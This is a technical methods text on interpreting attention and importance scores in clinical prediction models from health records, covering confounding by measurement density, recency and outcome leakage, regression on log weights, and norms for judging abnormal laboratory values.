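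In models built like language models, researchers must also decide how to handle a sink, a single token that receives most of the attention. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, studied ten pretrained models that tend to have one, usually at the first token. They recommend reporting the sink's share separately from the way the rest is divided. If a start marker in a hospital record took 80% of the weight, 40 events would share the other 20%, and their scaled scores would average 0.2 instead of 1. When Papamichalis and Ruane compared attention heads by standard measures of similarity, 17% to 47% of the judgments about which of two heads was more similar changed depending on whether they kept the sink or dropped it and rescaled the rest.

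### Measurement density

A chart of total attention per hour can show a steep rise towards the prediction time even if every event has the same weight. Suppose a 24-hour record has 40 events, 30 of them in the last six hours. Equal weights would give those six hours 75% of the total attention.

The mean scaled score corrects for this. For any period, it equals the period's share of the weight divided by its share of the events. If the last six hours had 75% of the events and 80% of the weight, their events would average 0.80/0.75 = 1.07, and the earlier events would average 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. A late event would have, on average, about a third more weight than an early one, although the chart of totals would show 80% against 20%. Both the total weight of a period and the mean score of its events are worth reporting.

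*SAVEHR* (Mallya, Overhage and colleagues, 2019) predicted the onset of four chronic diseases, including diabetes and heart failure, from a year of diagnosis and procedure codes that ended 15 months before onset. The model gives each quarter of that year an attention weight, and the average weights, from first quarter to last, were 0.23, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.35. The last quarter therefore had about 1.4 times an equal share. But attention also rose with the number of diagnosis codes in a quarter and was close to zero for quarters without any. If patients had more codes in the last quarter, that could explain some of its extra attention. Comparing quarters with the same number of codes would show how much. The wide error bars in the paper's plot show that the busiest quarter didn't always get the most attention.

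Density is hard to deal with because it also carries information about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed the laboratory tests of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Three-year survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken less than a day after their previous one, and 97.4% among those with an abnormally low count taken at least a year after. Doctors rarely repeat the test within a day unless they think the patient is sick. In 118 of 174 types of test, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

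Uneven sampling can create a pattern over time that looks biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients. According to the review, hospitals usually draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three to four hours later, while tests at other hours more often come from patients who worry the staff. If a model always makes its prediction at 9 a.m., events from a few hours earlier will include many routine results. It therefore helps to add columns to the table for the event's clock time and the time since the previous reading of the same variable.

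A more direct check is to hold the number of events constant. Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, either chosen at random or spread across the 48 hours, and ran unchanged models on the thinned records. In data from other hospitals, the spread measurements gave better predictions than the random ones for all four sets of features tested, so timing mattered even when the number of measurements was the same. An analyst can similarly thin the busy hours before computing scores, but the model then receives records unlike those it was trained on.

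### Why a simple correlation misleads

The obvious next step is to correlate the scores with recency and then with abnormality. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the six-event record, the rank correlation of the weights is 0.83 with recency and −0.20 with |z|. The rule adds 0.5 to the raw score for every standard deviation of abnormality, yet these two correlations alone would suggest that the model favours recent results and, if anything, slightly favours normal ones.

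The correlation is misleading because the abnormal results in this record are mostly old. Lactate is the most abnormal result and the oldest. Its abnormality adds 1.5 to its raw score, but its age subtracts 2.0. Sodium is almost perfectly normal but gets a high weight because it is one hour old. Across the six events, the rank correlation between abnormality and recency is −0.71, so comparing weights with abnormality largely amounts to comparing old events with new ones.

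When two events are close in age, the older one can have more weight. The lactate result is only two hours older than the creatinine result but has 2.9 times its weight.

The opposite error is also a serious risk in real records. When a patient deteriorates, staff repeat tests whose results worry them, so abnormal results can cluster shortly before the prediction. A model whose weights depended on time alone would then show a positive correlation between weight and abnormality.

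### Regression on the logarithm of the weights

Regression can estimate the effects of time and abnormality together. If Z stands for the sum in the softmax formula, Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), taking logarithms gives

log αᵢ = sᵢ − log Z

Z is the same for every event in a patient's record. In the invented record, Z is 4.52 and log Z is 1.51. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, uses this identity to recover raw scores from attention weights. Subtracting the average log weight from each log weight removes Z and leaves each raw score minus the average raw score. The result is −0.10 for lactate and −1.15 for creatinine. The difference between these results is 1.05, the same as the difference between the raw scores.

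A regression achieves the same by giving each patient p a separate intercept aₚ, which absorbs −log Z:

log αₚᵢ = aₚ + b·hₚᵢ + c·|zₚᵢ| + error

Fitting this to the six events gives b = −0.1, c = 0.5 and an intercept of −1.51. The fit recovers the rule exactly because the rule is linear in h and |z| and nothing else affects the weights. In a trained network, many other things affect the weights, so b and c describe average tendencies.

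Exponentiating a coefficient gives its multiplier on the weight. An event one hour older than an equally abnormal one has about 10% less weight (exp(−0.1) = 0.90), and an event twelve hours older has 70% less. Each additional standard deviation of abnormality multiplies the weight by exp(0.5) = 1.65, enough to offset five hours of age. These figures describe only the weights, and only a deletion test on the same record would show how much the prediction depends on the lactate.

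The simple comparison went wrong because the more abnormal values in this record tend to be older. Each additional standard deviation of abnormality goes with 5.4 more hours of age on average. That extra age lowers the raw score by 0.54, which slightly more than cancels the gain of 0.5 from abnormality, so a regression on |z| alone gives a slope of −0.04. A regression on h alone gives −0.055, about half the true effect of time, because the old lactate's abnormality raises its weight.

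Leaving out the patient intercepts would introduce another error. Weights are smaller on average in longer records, which tend to belong to sicker patients. In Rusanov and colleagues' study, patients with severe disease had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients. Sicker patients also have more abnormal results. Without separate intercepts, the regression could link abnormal results to low weights only because those results tend to be in longer records.

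Because each patient has an intercept, dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights also leaves b and c unchanged. The rescaling adds the same constant to every remaining log weight in the record, and the patient's intercept absorbs it. Statisticians call proportions that sum to one compositional data and often analyse them through ratios because rescaling does not change ratios. *A Guideline for the Statistical Analysis of Compositional Data in Immunology* (2022) adds that the coefficients are the same whichever of the usual log ratios one uses.

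### Scores that need a different regression

The regression's intercepts have to match the way the weights are normalised. If the weights sum to one separately for each variable, as in Kaji and colleagues' model, each combination of patient and variable has its own Z and needs its own intercept. The scores that Wang and colleagues compute for GARLIC need the same intercepts but no logarithm. The last step in computing them adds an equal amount to the score of every real reading of a variable, and the intercept can remove that amount exactly only if the regression uses the scores as they are.

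The analyst can't take the logarithm of signed contributions either, but can regress the contribution itself to study its direction and its absolute value to study its importance. LabTOP's scores are positive, but each is an average over 96 attention maps, and the logarithm of an average doesn't split into a raw score and a constant. Running the regression separately for each head avoids this problem.

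Weights of exactly zero, which can result from rounding, have no logarithm. Papamichalis and Ruane replace them with 0.000001 and check whether values ten times larger or smaller change the results. The check is necessary because the logarithm of 0.000001 is −13.8, while an equal share in a record of 401 events has a logarithm of −6.0, so a few replaced zeros can dominate the fit. *A Transformation-free Linear Regression for Compositional Outcomes and Predictors* (2020) describes a method that allows zeros, but it is designed for predictors that are themselves proportions, unlike hours and laboratory values. A Poisson regression with one intercept per patient is more suitable here. It fits the same formula directly to the weights, including zeros.

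### Variable type and curved relationships

Some kinds of event get high weights whatever their time or value. *Learning Hierarchical Representations of Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2019) ranks event types by their median attention score. Blood products ranked first for predicting death, and blood pH ranked first for predicting ICU admission. The top six types for the two tasks did not overlap. If staff order one of these tests mainly in the last hours before the prediction, its high weight will look like an effect of recency.

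Adding an intercept for each variable solves this by comparing lactates with lactates and heart rates with heart rates. The six-event record is too small for this regression, because five intercepts and two slopes make seven unknowns and there are only six rows. Thousands of patients would provide enough data, but the intercepts also change what c means. Some tests are abnormal more often than others because doctors order them only for very sick patients, and the intercepts remove that difference between tests. The regression is therefore worth fitting both with and without them.

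The relationship may also not be linear. Attention might fall steeply as measurements get up to two hours older than the prediction, then level off. With laboratory values, both low and high results can matter. Agniel and colleagues found three-year survival of 86.7% for patients with a low white cell count, 94.3% for those with a normal count and 87.9% for those with a high one. A straight line in z would nearly miss this pattern. Using |z| captures it but assumes the same effect for low and high results. Agniel and colleagues used generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each predictor instead of a straight line.

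Grouping is a simpler option. Im and colleagues compared LabTOP's accuracy across laboratory results grouped by time since the last measurement and, separately, by whether they were normal or abnormal under the reference ranges in MIMIC-IV. The same groups can replace h and |z| in the regression. Adding the product of h and |z| to the regression tests whether abnormality matters more for recent events than for old ones.

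### Uncertainty from patients and from training

Events from the same patient are not independent. They resemble each other, and because their weights sum to one, a higher weight for one event means lower weights for others. A table of 1,000 patients with 401 events each has 401,000 rows, and if standard software treats them all as independent, its margins of error will be misleadingly small. Resampling whole patients accounts for this dependence. The analyst draws 1,000 patients at random with replacement, keeps all the events of each, refits the regression and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting coefficients gives a confidence interval. Pike resampled patients this way for the single-hospital MIMIC data, and whole hospitals for eICU, which covers more than 200 hospitals.

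Long records supply more rows, so they have more influence on b and c. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* limited the number of sequences per patient, partly because patients who live longer contribute more of them. Weighting each row by one divided by the patient's number of events goes further and gives all patients equal influence. The better choice depends on the purpose. *MOTOR* (2023), which describes a model trained on medical records, evaluates its predictions both with patients weighted equally and with patients weighted by their number of visits, because weighting by visits better represents how often a clinic would use the model.

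Weighting patients equally can lead to a different conclusion than weighting hospitals equally. Pike tested whether adding measurement patterns to a model from the Boston hospital helped in eICU. When patients were weighted equally, the prediction error rose by 0.001, with a confidence interval that included zero. When hospitals were weighted equally, it rose by 0.003, and the interval excluded zero.

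Resampling patients does not measure how much the scores depend on the training run. GARLIC's learned graph, for example, changed from run to run, and Wang and colleagues averaged it over five runs. *OmniTFT* (2025), which forecasts vital signs and laboratory results, averages its attention weights over layers, heads and models trained on different parts of the data. It also plots how much the weights of the top ten features vary.

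It is better to fit the regression separately to each trained model before averaging, and to report every value of b and c. If c is 0.5 in three runs and −0.1 in two, the average of 0.26 suggests a moderate tendency to score abnormal results higher that none of the five models has.

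## Why scores often rise towards the time of prediction

The regression can show that newer events tend to get higher weights, but not why. The model's design may force the weights to rise, or a network that processes the record in order may carry old information into its last steps. Recent results may also be better predictors, or the record may run so close to the outcome that its last entries already describe the outcome. Readers of a highlighted chart tend to assume that recent results are better predictors, so an analyst needs to check the other three explanations before accepting this.

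### The rises that researchers have measured

The four quarterly weights that Mallya and colleagues reported in 2019 are averages over a whole test set. Only the weight for the last quarter, nearest to disease onset, stood out. The weights apply to the states of a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the year both forwards and backwards, so each state can hold information from all four quarters.

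Rosnati and Fortuin (2021) found a similar hourly pattern in an early sepsis model, described in *MGP-AttTCN*. They used MIMIC-III records, with a statistical model to estimate hourly values from the irregular measurements. Their network gives each hour one weight that counts towards sepsis and one that counts against it. They report that these weights are small far from the prediction time and grow as it approaches, and illustrate this with one randomly chosen patient.

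Short records may explain part of that rise. The network always receives 25 hourly steps, and Rosnati and Fortuin fill the start of shorter records with zeros. Half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 3.4 hours of admission. Rosnati and Fortuin excluded patients with fewer than 40 measurements, which removes many of the shortest records, but the early steps are probably still empty in many of the rest. Averaging the weights only over patients with 25 full hours of data would remove this effect.

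Rosnati and Fortuin also trained a version without the time weights, which was about as accurate as the full model on their own sepsis labels. Timing may still have mattered, because the network has a second set of weights, one for each variable at each hour, and these can rise over time too.

*Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) uses the most regularly spaced data. Its 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease each saw a specialist every three months for two years, for a total of eight visits. The task was to predict end-stage renal disease, when patients need dialysis or a transplant, and 86 patients reached it. Because the visits followed a fixed schedule, a build-up of measurements before the prediction is unlikely to explain any rise in importance scores.

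Li and Padman trained RETAIN and their own model, CoI, on these patients. RETAIN's average weight rose from about 0.09 at the second visit to 0.22 at the eighth, or from 0.7 to 1.8 times an equal share. CoI's weights stayed low until the middle of the period and reached about 0.29 at each of the last two visits. CoI's sigmoid function keeps each weight between 0 and 1 but doesn't make the weights sum to 1, so the shapes of the two curves are easier to compare than their heights.

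### Time decay built into the model

Some networks multiply older information by a factor that shrinks with time. GRU-D, one of the recurrent networks in the AUROC comparison above, uses the factor

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

where δ is the time since the last measurement of a variable, and training sets w and b. The network uses one such factor to shrink its hidden state and another to move the last measured value towards the average. Suppose w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. The factor is then 0.82 after two hours and 0.30 after twelve. If the average lactate is 2.0 mmol/L, a twelve-hour-old result of 4.8 enters the network as 0.30 × 4.8 + 0.70 × 2.0 = 2.8. Training can make the decay slow or switch it off, but the factor can never exceed one, so an old value can't gain influence by ageing.

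Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, survey many designs of this kind. One of them, ATTAIN, puts the decay directly into the importance score. It combines the network's past states using the weights

Wᵢ = αᵢ · δ(t − tᵢ)

Here αᵢ is a learned attention weight, and δ is now a function that falls as event i gets older. Suppose two events have the same αᵢ, but one is two hours old and the other is twenty. With the function 1/log(e + Δt), which another network in the survey uses, the newer event gets about twice the combined weight of the older one. With 1/Δt, it gets ten times as much. This difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of function.

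One factor in each of ATTAIN's combined weights is a formula fixed in advance, and each past state also contains information from the events before it. The weights therefore don't show exactly which past events drove each prediction, although Das and colleagues describe them that way.

The analyst can plot α and δ separately to see how much of the rise comes from δ. But α can be flat even when recent events are more useful than old ones, because a network with a built-in decay factor doesn't also need to learn to weight recent events more heavily. The analyst should also train a version without δ. If its attention still rises towards the time of prediction, the built-in decay doesn't fully explain the rise.

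Memory can also decay in networks that don't track elapsed time. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent network, multiplies its stored memory at every step by a number between 0 and 1 called the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, 8% of a memory is left after 24 steps. Das and colleagues call this a structural bias towards exponential forgetting. Training can keep the gate close to 1, though, and at 0.99 the network would retain 79% after 24 steps.

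Newer designs often leave the effect of time to training. Goncalves, Liu and Ray (2026), in *EHRAdapt*, feed hospital records into a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. For each pair of events, they add a bias to the raw attention score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + b(tᵢ − tⱼ)

The first term measures how well the vectors of the two events match. The second is a bias that depends only on the time between them, which the model sorts into 16 ranges. A bias of −1 multiplies an event's weight by 0.37 before the softmax rescales the weights. All the biases start at zero, so any extra weight they give to recent events comes from training. The fixed language model may also give more weight to nearby words, and the biases are added on top of that.

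One check that works for all these designs is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and retrain the model. No event can then predict the outcome except by chance. If the scores still rise towards the prediction time, the rise comes from the design or the way the records were prepared, as with the zeros in short sepsis records.

### Late steps that summarise earlier events

A recurrent network carries old information forward, so high attention on its last step may be partly due to much older events. For this reason, Rosnati and Fortuin consider attention over LSTM states hard to interpret in terms of time, and they apply their weights to the hourly values instead.

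In an arthritis model, the last visit gets most of the attention weight, and earlier visits get less the further they are from the prediction, as one would expect from such summaries. Trottet, Allam and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases*, used the records of 10,589 patients in a Swiss registry to predict the next score on two scales of disease activity. Their network, DAS-Net, runs an LSTM over the clinical visits and applies attention to its states.

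Yet DAS-Net also appears to use older visits. Its error fell as more earlier visits became available, and fell steeply once there were at least three. It also did slightly better than XGBoost, which received only the latest value of each variable. DAS-Net's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores) was 0.510 against XGBoost's 0.534 on one scale, and 0.965 against 0.992 on the other. Using the patient's last score as the prediction did much worse, with errors of 0.842 and 1.475.

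These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the older visits. Patients with long histories may be easier to predict, and DAS-Net differs from XGBoost in other ways besides its access to history. An ordinary LSTM with the full history did better than XGBoost on one scale and worse on the other. Older visits probably help a little, but a chart of attention over LSTM states would not show how much.

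How to interpret the high weight on the last step depends on the forget gate's value. At 0.9, the state has lost most of the information from 24 steps earlier, and the network does depend mainly on recent events. If the value is 0.99, the state still holds most of that information, and the same chart greatly overstates how much the network depends on recent events.

An artificial signal can test whether high attention on late steps is evidence that the information came from late events. The analyst adds an invented event to the first hours of some records, sets the outcomes to match it and retrains the network. If the network then predicts well while its attention stays on the last hours, high attention there is not such evidence. The analyst can also train a network that reads the record from the latest event to the earliest. If the high attention moves to the oldest events, it follows the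 reading order.

### Recent results that predict better

The best evidence that recent data are more informative comes from models without built-in decay or hidden states. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in 388 categories, separately for the last year and for all earlier time. They gave the counts to LightGBM, a decision-tree method, to predict eight outcomes such as readmission and heart attack. The five most important features by Shapley value all came from the last year.

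LightGBM chooses between columns of counts only by how much they help with prediction. The two periods are coarse, though, so an event from yesterday counts the same as one from eleven months ago. Long-term illnesses also tend to appear in both periods. If the trees use only the recent count for such an illness, the older count gets little credit even though it contains much of the same information.

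Goncalves and colleagues ran a simple test on a finer time scale. They represented each patient by an average of fixed vectors for the events of the previous two months, and compared equal weights with weights that halve for each day further back. The daily halving improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, from 0.297 to 0.308 for infectious diseases and from 0.453 to 0.491 for respiratory illness. The researchers imposed this decay, but the higher scores show that it suited the data.

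In intensive care, Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, reported a much larger effect in a recurrent network that predicts death from 48 hourly steps of MIMIC-III data. Enguehard's scoring method searches for the largest part of the record that it can hide without changing the prediction, and gives high importance to the parts it can't hide. On average, importance rose towards hour 48. Enguehard then masked either the first or the last hours for patients whom the model expected to die. Masking the early hours changed little, but masking the last 12 hours made the model predict survival for all of them.

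This doesn't mean that the last 12 hours held all the information. Enguehard filled each gap in the record with the previous available value, so a result from hour 10 may also occupy hour 13 and later hours. Masking the last 12 hours removes these copies along with the newer results, whereas masking the first 12 leaves the copies in place. The effect of masking also depends on the replacement values. In the main experiments, Enguehard replaced masked values with either the patient's own average or zero, which is the population average in these data. With zeros, the record would end in 12 hours of average results, and a network that processes the record forwards in time could easily treat that as a recovery.

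Pike instead removed actual measurements and recalculated the model's inputs from what was left. It measured error with log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. In the eICU hospitals, the model that used latest values and trends had a log loss of 0.294 with complete records. Removing the last 12 hours of measurements raised the log loss by 0.007 more than removing the same number at random. Late measurements were more useful than average, but only modestly.

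The effect was larger, at 0.032, for the model that also used when and how often staff took measurements. Twelve hours without any measurements is an unusual pattern, so some of this effect may come from giving the model records unlike those it was trained on. A further test, on models that Pike trained on the eICU data, supports this. With the last 12 hours removed, the model that used measurement patterns performed 0.018 worse than the one that didn't. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model, cut the gap to 0.008.

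Both researchers took models trained on complete records and tested them without the late hours. A remove-and-retrain test, which also removes the late events from the training data and retrains the model from scratch, would better measure how much information only the late events contain.

### Late entries that record the outcome

Recent events can also predict well because the outcome has already begun. If a record runs until shortly before death, it may contain an order for comfort care, which indicates that the staff expect the patient to die. A model that uses this order will be accurate, but the staff will learn nothing new from its prediction.

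Sepsis models are especially prone to this problem because researchers define the onset of sepsis from the patient's record. Rosnati and Fortuin require signs of a suspected infection and a rise of two points on the SOFA scale of organ failure. Their model's inputs include creatinine and platelet counts, which SOFA uses to score kidney function and blood clotting. If the record ends at onset, its last hours may therefore contain early signs of the change that defines the outcome.

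Rosnati and Fortuin also made copies of each record that end one to six hours before onset. They used these copies to compare accuracy, but the weights could be compared in the same way. If the weights rose steeply in records ending at onset but barely rose in those ending six hours earlier, that would suggest the rise comes from closeness to the outcome.

A similar concern applies to the kidney data. Li and Padman describe the last visits, where the weights peak, as the phase of accelerated decline before end-stage disease. Their example of a chain of influence starts at the sixth visit with stage 5 kidney disease, the most advanced stage. A model that predicts end-stage disease from stage 5 may be correct, but the patient's doctors already know that the kidneys are failing.

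In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, models predict whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within the next year. The most influential diagnoses were disorders of the liver, bile ducts and digestive system, and codes for digestive tumours in general were also strong predictors. One patient who later received the diagnosis had a recorded bile duct blockage, which a pancreatic tumour can cause. A prediction based on such signs can still be useful if it leads to an earlier diagnosis, but it is much less useful if a code for a digestive tumour means that doctors have already found the cancer and haven't yet classified it.

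Leaving a gap between the last input and the outcome reduces the problem. Trottet and colleagues used only events from at least 15 days before the predicted score. Mallya and colleagues left a gap of 15 months, so closeness to the outcome probably doesn't explain the high weight on their last quarter. When patients die at different times after the prediction, the analyst can also compare scores for those who died within a day and those who died a week or more later. If scores rise steeply only in the first group, the late events probably describe patients who were already dying.

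### Older events that keep a high weight

Early events sometimes score highly too. In Li and Padman's kidney data, the weights of both RETAIN and CoI formed a rough U, with more weight on the first visit than on those just after it. The kidney specialists they consulted found this sensible because a patient's initial condition is a strong guide to the later course, while routine visits in between add less information.

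The networks may also have contributed to the U shape. CoI computes its time weights with a network that processes the visits in both directions, so one of its passes ends at the first visit. If attention favours the states that incorporate the most input, the weights should peak at both ends. The network of Mallya and colleagues is also bidirectional, and its first quarter had slightly more weight than the second and third. That difference is small, though, and the start of a hospital stay can get high scores for other reasons.

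Some models are designed to preserve old information. T-LSTM, another network in the survey by Das and colleagues, splits its memory into short-term and long-term parts. Only the short-term part decays with time, so a diagnosis from years ago can still influence the prediction.

Older measurements were also useful in Pike's experiments. A model trained in Boston reached an AUROC of 0.790 in the eICU hospitals with little more than the latest values, and 0.819 with summaries of the whole 48 hours. This contradicts Enguehard's conclusion that the last measurements matter more than the patient's overall course. When Pike kept only a quarter of the measurements, the most recent quarter gave better predictions than a random quarter for three of the four feature sets. The exception was the set that added trends to the latest values, perhaps because a trend is hard to estimate from the last few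 hours alone.

Even where recent events are more informative, a model can perform well without information about their timing. Goncalves and colleagues also tested a random forest, a decision-tree method, on counts of events over the two months. It scored 0.330 for infectious diseases, compared with 0.308 for the average with daily halving.

### Telling the causes apart

The sentence "The model attends to recent events" is compatible with all four causes because it describes only where the weights are high. It would be true of a network with built-in decay that had learned nothing, and of one that stores an old diagnosis in its last state. "Recent results predict better" is a claim about the data, so it should hold for different kinds of model, including those without decay or hidden states, and should still hold after a model is retrained.

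A deletion test, which removes events from the input of a fixed model, can't show by itself whether recent visits are more informative or the model just discounts older ones. Li and Padman masked single visits in the kidney data and measured the change in CoI's output before it was converted to a risk. The average change was 0.42 for the visit with the most attention, 0.17 for one ranked in the middle and 0.08 for the one with the least. CoI therefore depends more on the visits it weights highly. But a network designed to shrink all older information would also depend on recent visits, and would pass the same test even if older visits were just as informative.

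Three checks together can separate the causes. First, the analyst trains the original model on shuffled outcomes and looks at its scores. Second, the analyst trains a model without built-in decay twice, once on records without the late events and once on records without the same number of older events, and compares the losses in accuracy. Third, the analyst repeats this comparison on records that end well before the outcome. The table lists the results to expect if there is only one cause.

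| Cause of the rise | Scores after training on shuffled outcomes | Extra loss from retraining without late events | The same loss with a gap before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in decay | Still rise | None | None |
| Late steps summarise earlier events | Mostly level | None | None |
| Recent results predict better | Level | Clear | Still present, perhaps smaller |
| Late entries record the outcome | Level | Clear | Little or none |

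Real models will often give mixed results. In the kidney data, for example, recent visits may be more informative, some may record kidneys that are already failing, and the network may add weight to the states at either end. The last check also depends on the length of the gap. Six hours may be enough for sepsis, but an undiagnosed tumour can produce symptoms for months, so the analyst should try several lengths and report how the loss changes.

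## Whether scores rise with abnormal laboratory values

Abnormality has no agreed measure, unlike an event's age, which is the same number of hours whoever calculates it. An analyst first has to decide what counts as normal, and the same importance scores can appear to rise with abnormality under one definition and be unrelated to it under another.

### Choosing a norm

A result for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, can be abnormal by one norm and normal by another. In the invented example below, one patient's creatinine has risen from 0.6 to 1.2 mg/dL since admission. Another patient has long-standing kidney disease and a steady 3.0 mg/dL. Creatinine results at their hospital average 1.4 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

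| Norm | Creatinine 1.2, up from 0.6 | Creatinine 3.0, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reference range (0.7–1.3) | Normal | High |
| Population decile | Seventh of ten | Top |
| Standardised value z | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Ratio to the patient's own baseline | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The second patient's result is abnormal by the first three norms, and the first patient's is abnormal by the last. Many doctors would worry more about the first patient, because a sudden doubling suggests that the kidneys have just been injured. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) uses a similar rule to define one of the outcomes its model predicts, recording a kidney complication when creatinine reaches 4.0 mg/dL or at least twice its value at admission. Only the first patient meets this definition, so a high score for the "normal" 1.2 would be reasonable in a model trained on this outcome.

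Reference ranges usually cover the middle 95% of results from healthy people. They are the natural choice for checking whether scores match what a clinician sees flagged in the record. In intensive care, however, most results of some tests fall outside the range, so splitting them into normal and abnormal separates patients poorly.

Deciles compare patients with each other instead. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying surprise in clinical care*, sort all the results of a test in their training data into ten equal groups, from Q0 for the lowest to Q9 for the highest. A tenth of the results fall in the top group whether or not they would worry a doctor. Because the comparison is with other hospital patients, a result in a middle decile can still be clinically abnormal. For oxygen saturation, the lowest group includes everything up to 93%, so it combines slightly low readings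 with dangerous ones.

A patient's own baseline is the hardest norm to establish. Oded and Shahar use the value at admission, but some patients arrive with kidneys that are already failing. If the first patient's creatinine had doubled to 1.2 at home and stayed there, the ratio of the current value to the admission value would be 1.0. An earlier outpatient result would be a better baseline where one exists.

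The norm should also fit the input the model received. Burkhart and colleagues' model receives only the decile, so its scores can't distinguish two results in the same decile except through their context. Oded and Shahar convert values into named clinical states, so glucose results of 260 and 300 mg/dL both become "severe hyperglycemia". Kaji and colleagues replaced values above the 95th percentile with the median, so a very high result can't get a high score for being high in their model.

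An analyst can't tell from a model's accuracy which norm suits it. When Oded and Shahar replaced their expert-defined states with bins based on standard deviations, the model predicted about as well. The analyst should therefore choose a main norm before looking at the scores and also report the results for the others. Including both |z| and the change from baseline in a regression shows whether scores follow one, the other or both.

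### Comparing results of the same test

Some tests get high scores whatever their results, so the effect of abnormality is easier to see within a single test, for example by comparing the scores of lactates of 6 and lactates of 1 measured at similar times before the prediction.

A simple way to check whether scores rise with abnormal values is to sort the results of one test into bins by value and plot the average scaled score in each bin. For some tests the plot may be U-shaped, as with Agniel and colleagues' white cell counts. Potassium is a likely example because very low and very high levels can both disturb the heart rhythm.

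Taking the absolute value |z| handles both extremes of potassium but fails for tests with skewed distributions. Suppose lactate averages 2.0 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 1.5. No result can be below zero, so the lowest possible z is −1.3, while a lactate of 8 has a z of 4. Almost every large |z| therefore comes from a high result. A low lactate is also harmless, unlike a low potassium, so |z| treats deviations as equal when a doctor would not. Using separate slopes for values above and below the norm solves both problems.

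Analyzing each lab test separately creates many comparisons. If a dataset has 100 lab tests and the scores are unrelated to abnormality, about five tests will still show a significant relation at the usual 5% threshold. The five best-looking plots out of 100 are therefore weak evidence, and showing all 100 or a set chosen in advance is better.

### One patient scored by I-STraTS

Researchers have mostly studied abnormal results through individual patients. Tipirneni and Reddy's case of the 85-year-old woman is one of the more detailed, because I-STraTS produces signed contributions. These were the five variables with the largest average contributions:

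| Variable | Values on the first day | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 85 | 0.458 |
| Lactate | 1.7–6.4 mmol/L | 0.175 |
| LDH | 275–306 IU/L | 0.115 |
| Platelet count | 127–132 thousand per µL | 0.100 |
| RDW (variation in red cell size) | 22.0–22.1% | 0.083 |

Tipirneni and Reddy describe the four laboratory variables as abnormal. This is limited evidence that scores rise with abnormal values, because the patient was dying and probably had many abnormal results. If 60% of her 58 measured variables had been abnormal, four chosen at random would all be abnormal 13% of the time. A list of the top five variables also doesn't show how many abnormal ones ranked near the bottom.

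The plots over time are more useful because they compare results of the same test. Higher lactate and LDH values had higher contributions than lower ones, and a blood glucose of 210 mg/dL also stood out from her lower readings. One would expect this pattern if the contributions followed abnormality, but it comes from a few readings in one person.

In the same plots, GCS-verbal, the part of a standard coma scale that rates speech, stayed at its lowest value of 1 all day, yet its contributions kept rising. The later readings were no more abnormal than the earlier ones, so their higher contributions must come from their timing or from other events that affect the attention weights. Someone who saw only the last reading could easily attribute its high contribution entirely to its very abnormal value.

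### Four patients scored by GARLIC

Wang and colleagues examined four patients: one who died and one who survived in PhysioNet 2012, and one with sepsis and one without in PhysioNet 2019. They chose only patients GARLIC had classified correctly.

In the patient with sepsis, scores were high when values first became abnormal, such as a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 38°C or a white cell count below 4,000 per µL. In the patient who died, scores were high during sudden changes in heart rate and blood pressure. These two cases fit the common impression that scores rise when values are abnormal.

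For the survivor, by contrast, oxygen supply and temperature got higher scores after they had returned to normal than while they were abnormal. Importance scores for the coma scale, where higher values are better, were highest for rising values above 8 in the survivor and for falling values below 8 in the patient who died. Wang and colleagues conclude that GARLIC gives high scores to whatever supports its prediction, whether that is a recovery or a decline.

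A model may score abnormal results highly in patients it expects to die and normal results highly in those it expects to live. These two patterns can cancel in an average over all patients, so the analyst should fit the regression separately for patients with high and low predicted risk. This is especially important for GARLIC because its scores have no sign.

The scores for the patient without sepsis are harder to explain. Several signals, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, had high scores around hour 21 even though they were stable, while similar values at other hours did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high scores may reflect noise or statistical patterns without a clear clinical meaning. They also argue that highlighting stable values is reasonable in a patient who is well, but this doesn't explain why hour 21 stood out.

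The way GARLIC computes and displays its scores may explain part of this. It combines each signal's weight with time weights that all signals share, so one high time weight can raise the scores of many signals at once. The chart also rescales scores within each signal, so even a flat line has a brightest point. The shared time weights also make the scores for the patient with sepsis harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues were encouraged that the scores of several signals peaked together after hour 12, when blood pressure and bicarbonate fell and heart rate and kidney markers rose. The signals did change together, but the shared weights would tend to make their scores peak together even if they had not.

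In the four cases, high scores fell on abnormal values, on values returning to normal and on values that never changed. Each has an explanation that sounds medically sensible, so the cases fit almost any pattern. The idea that GARLIC highlights evidence for its prediction is informative only if it rules out some patterns. One could predict, for example, that abnormal results score higher than normal ones in patients with a high predicted risk, and then check this in every test patient, including those the model got wrong.

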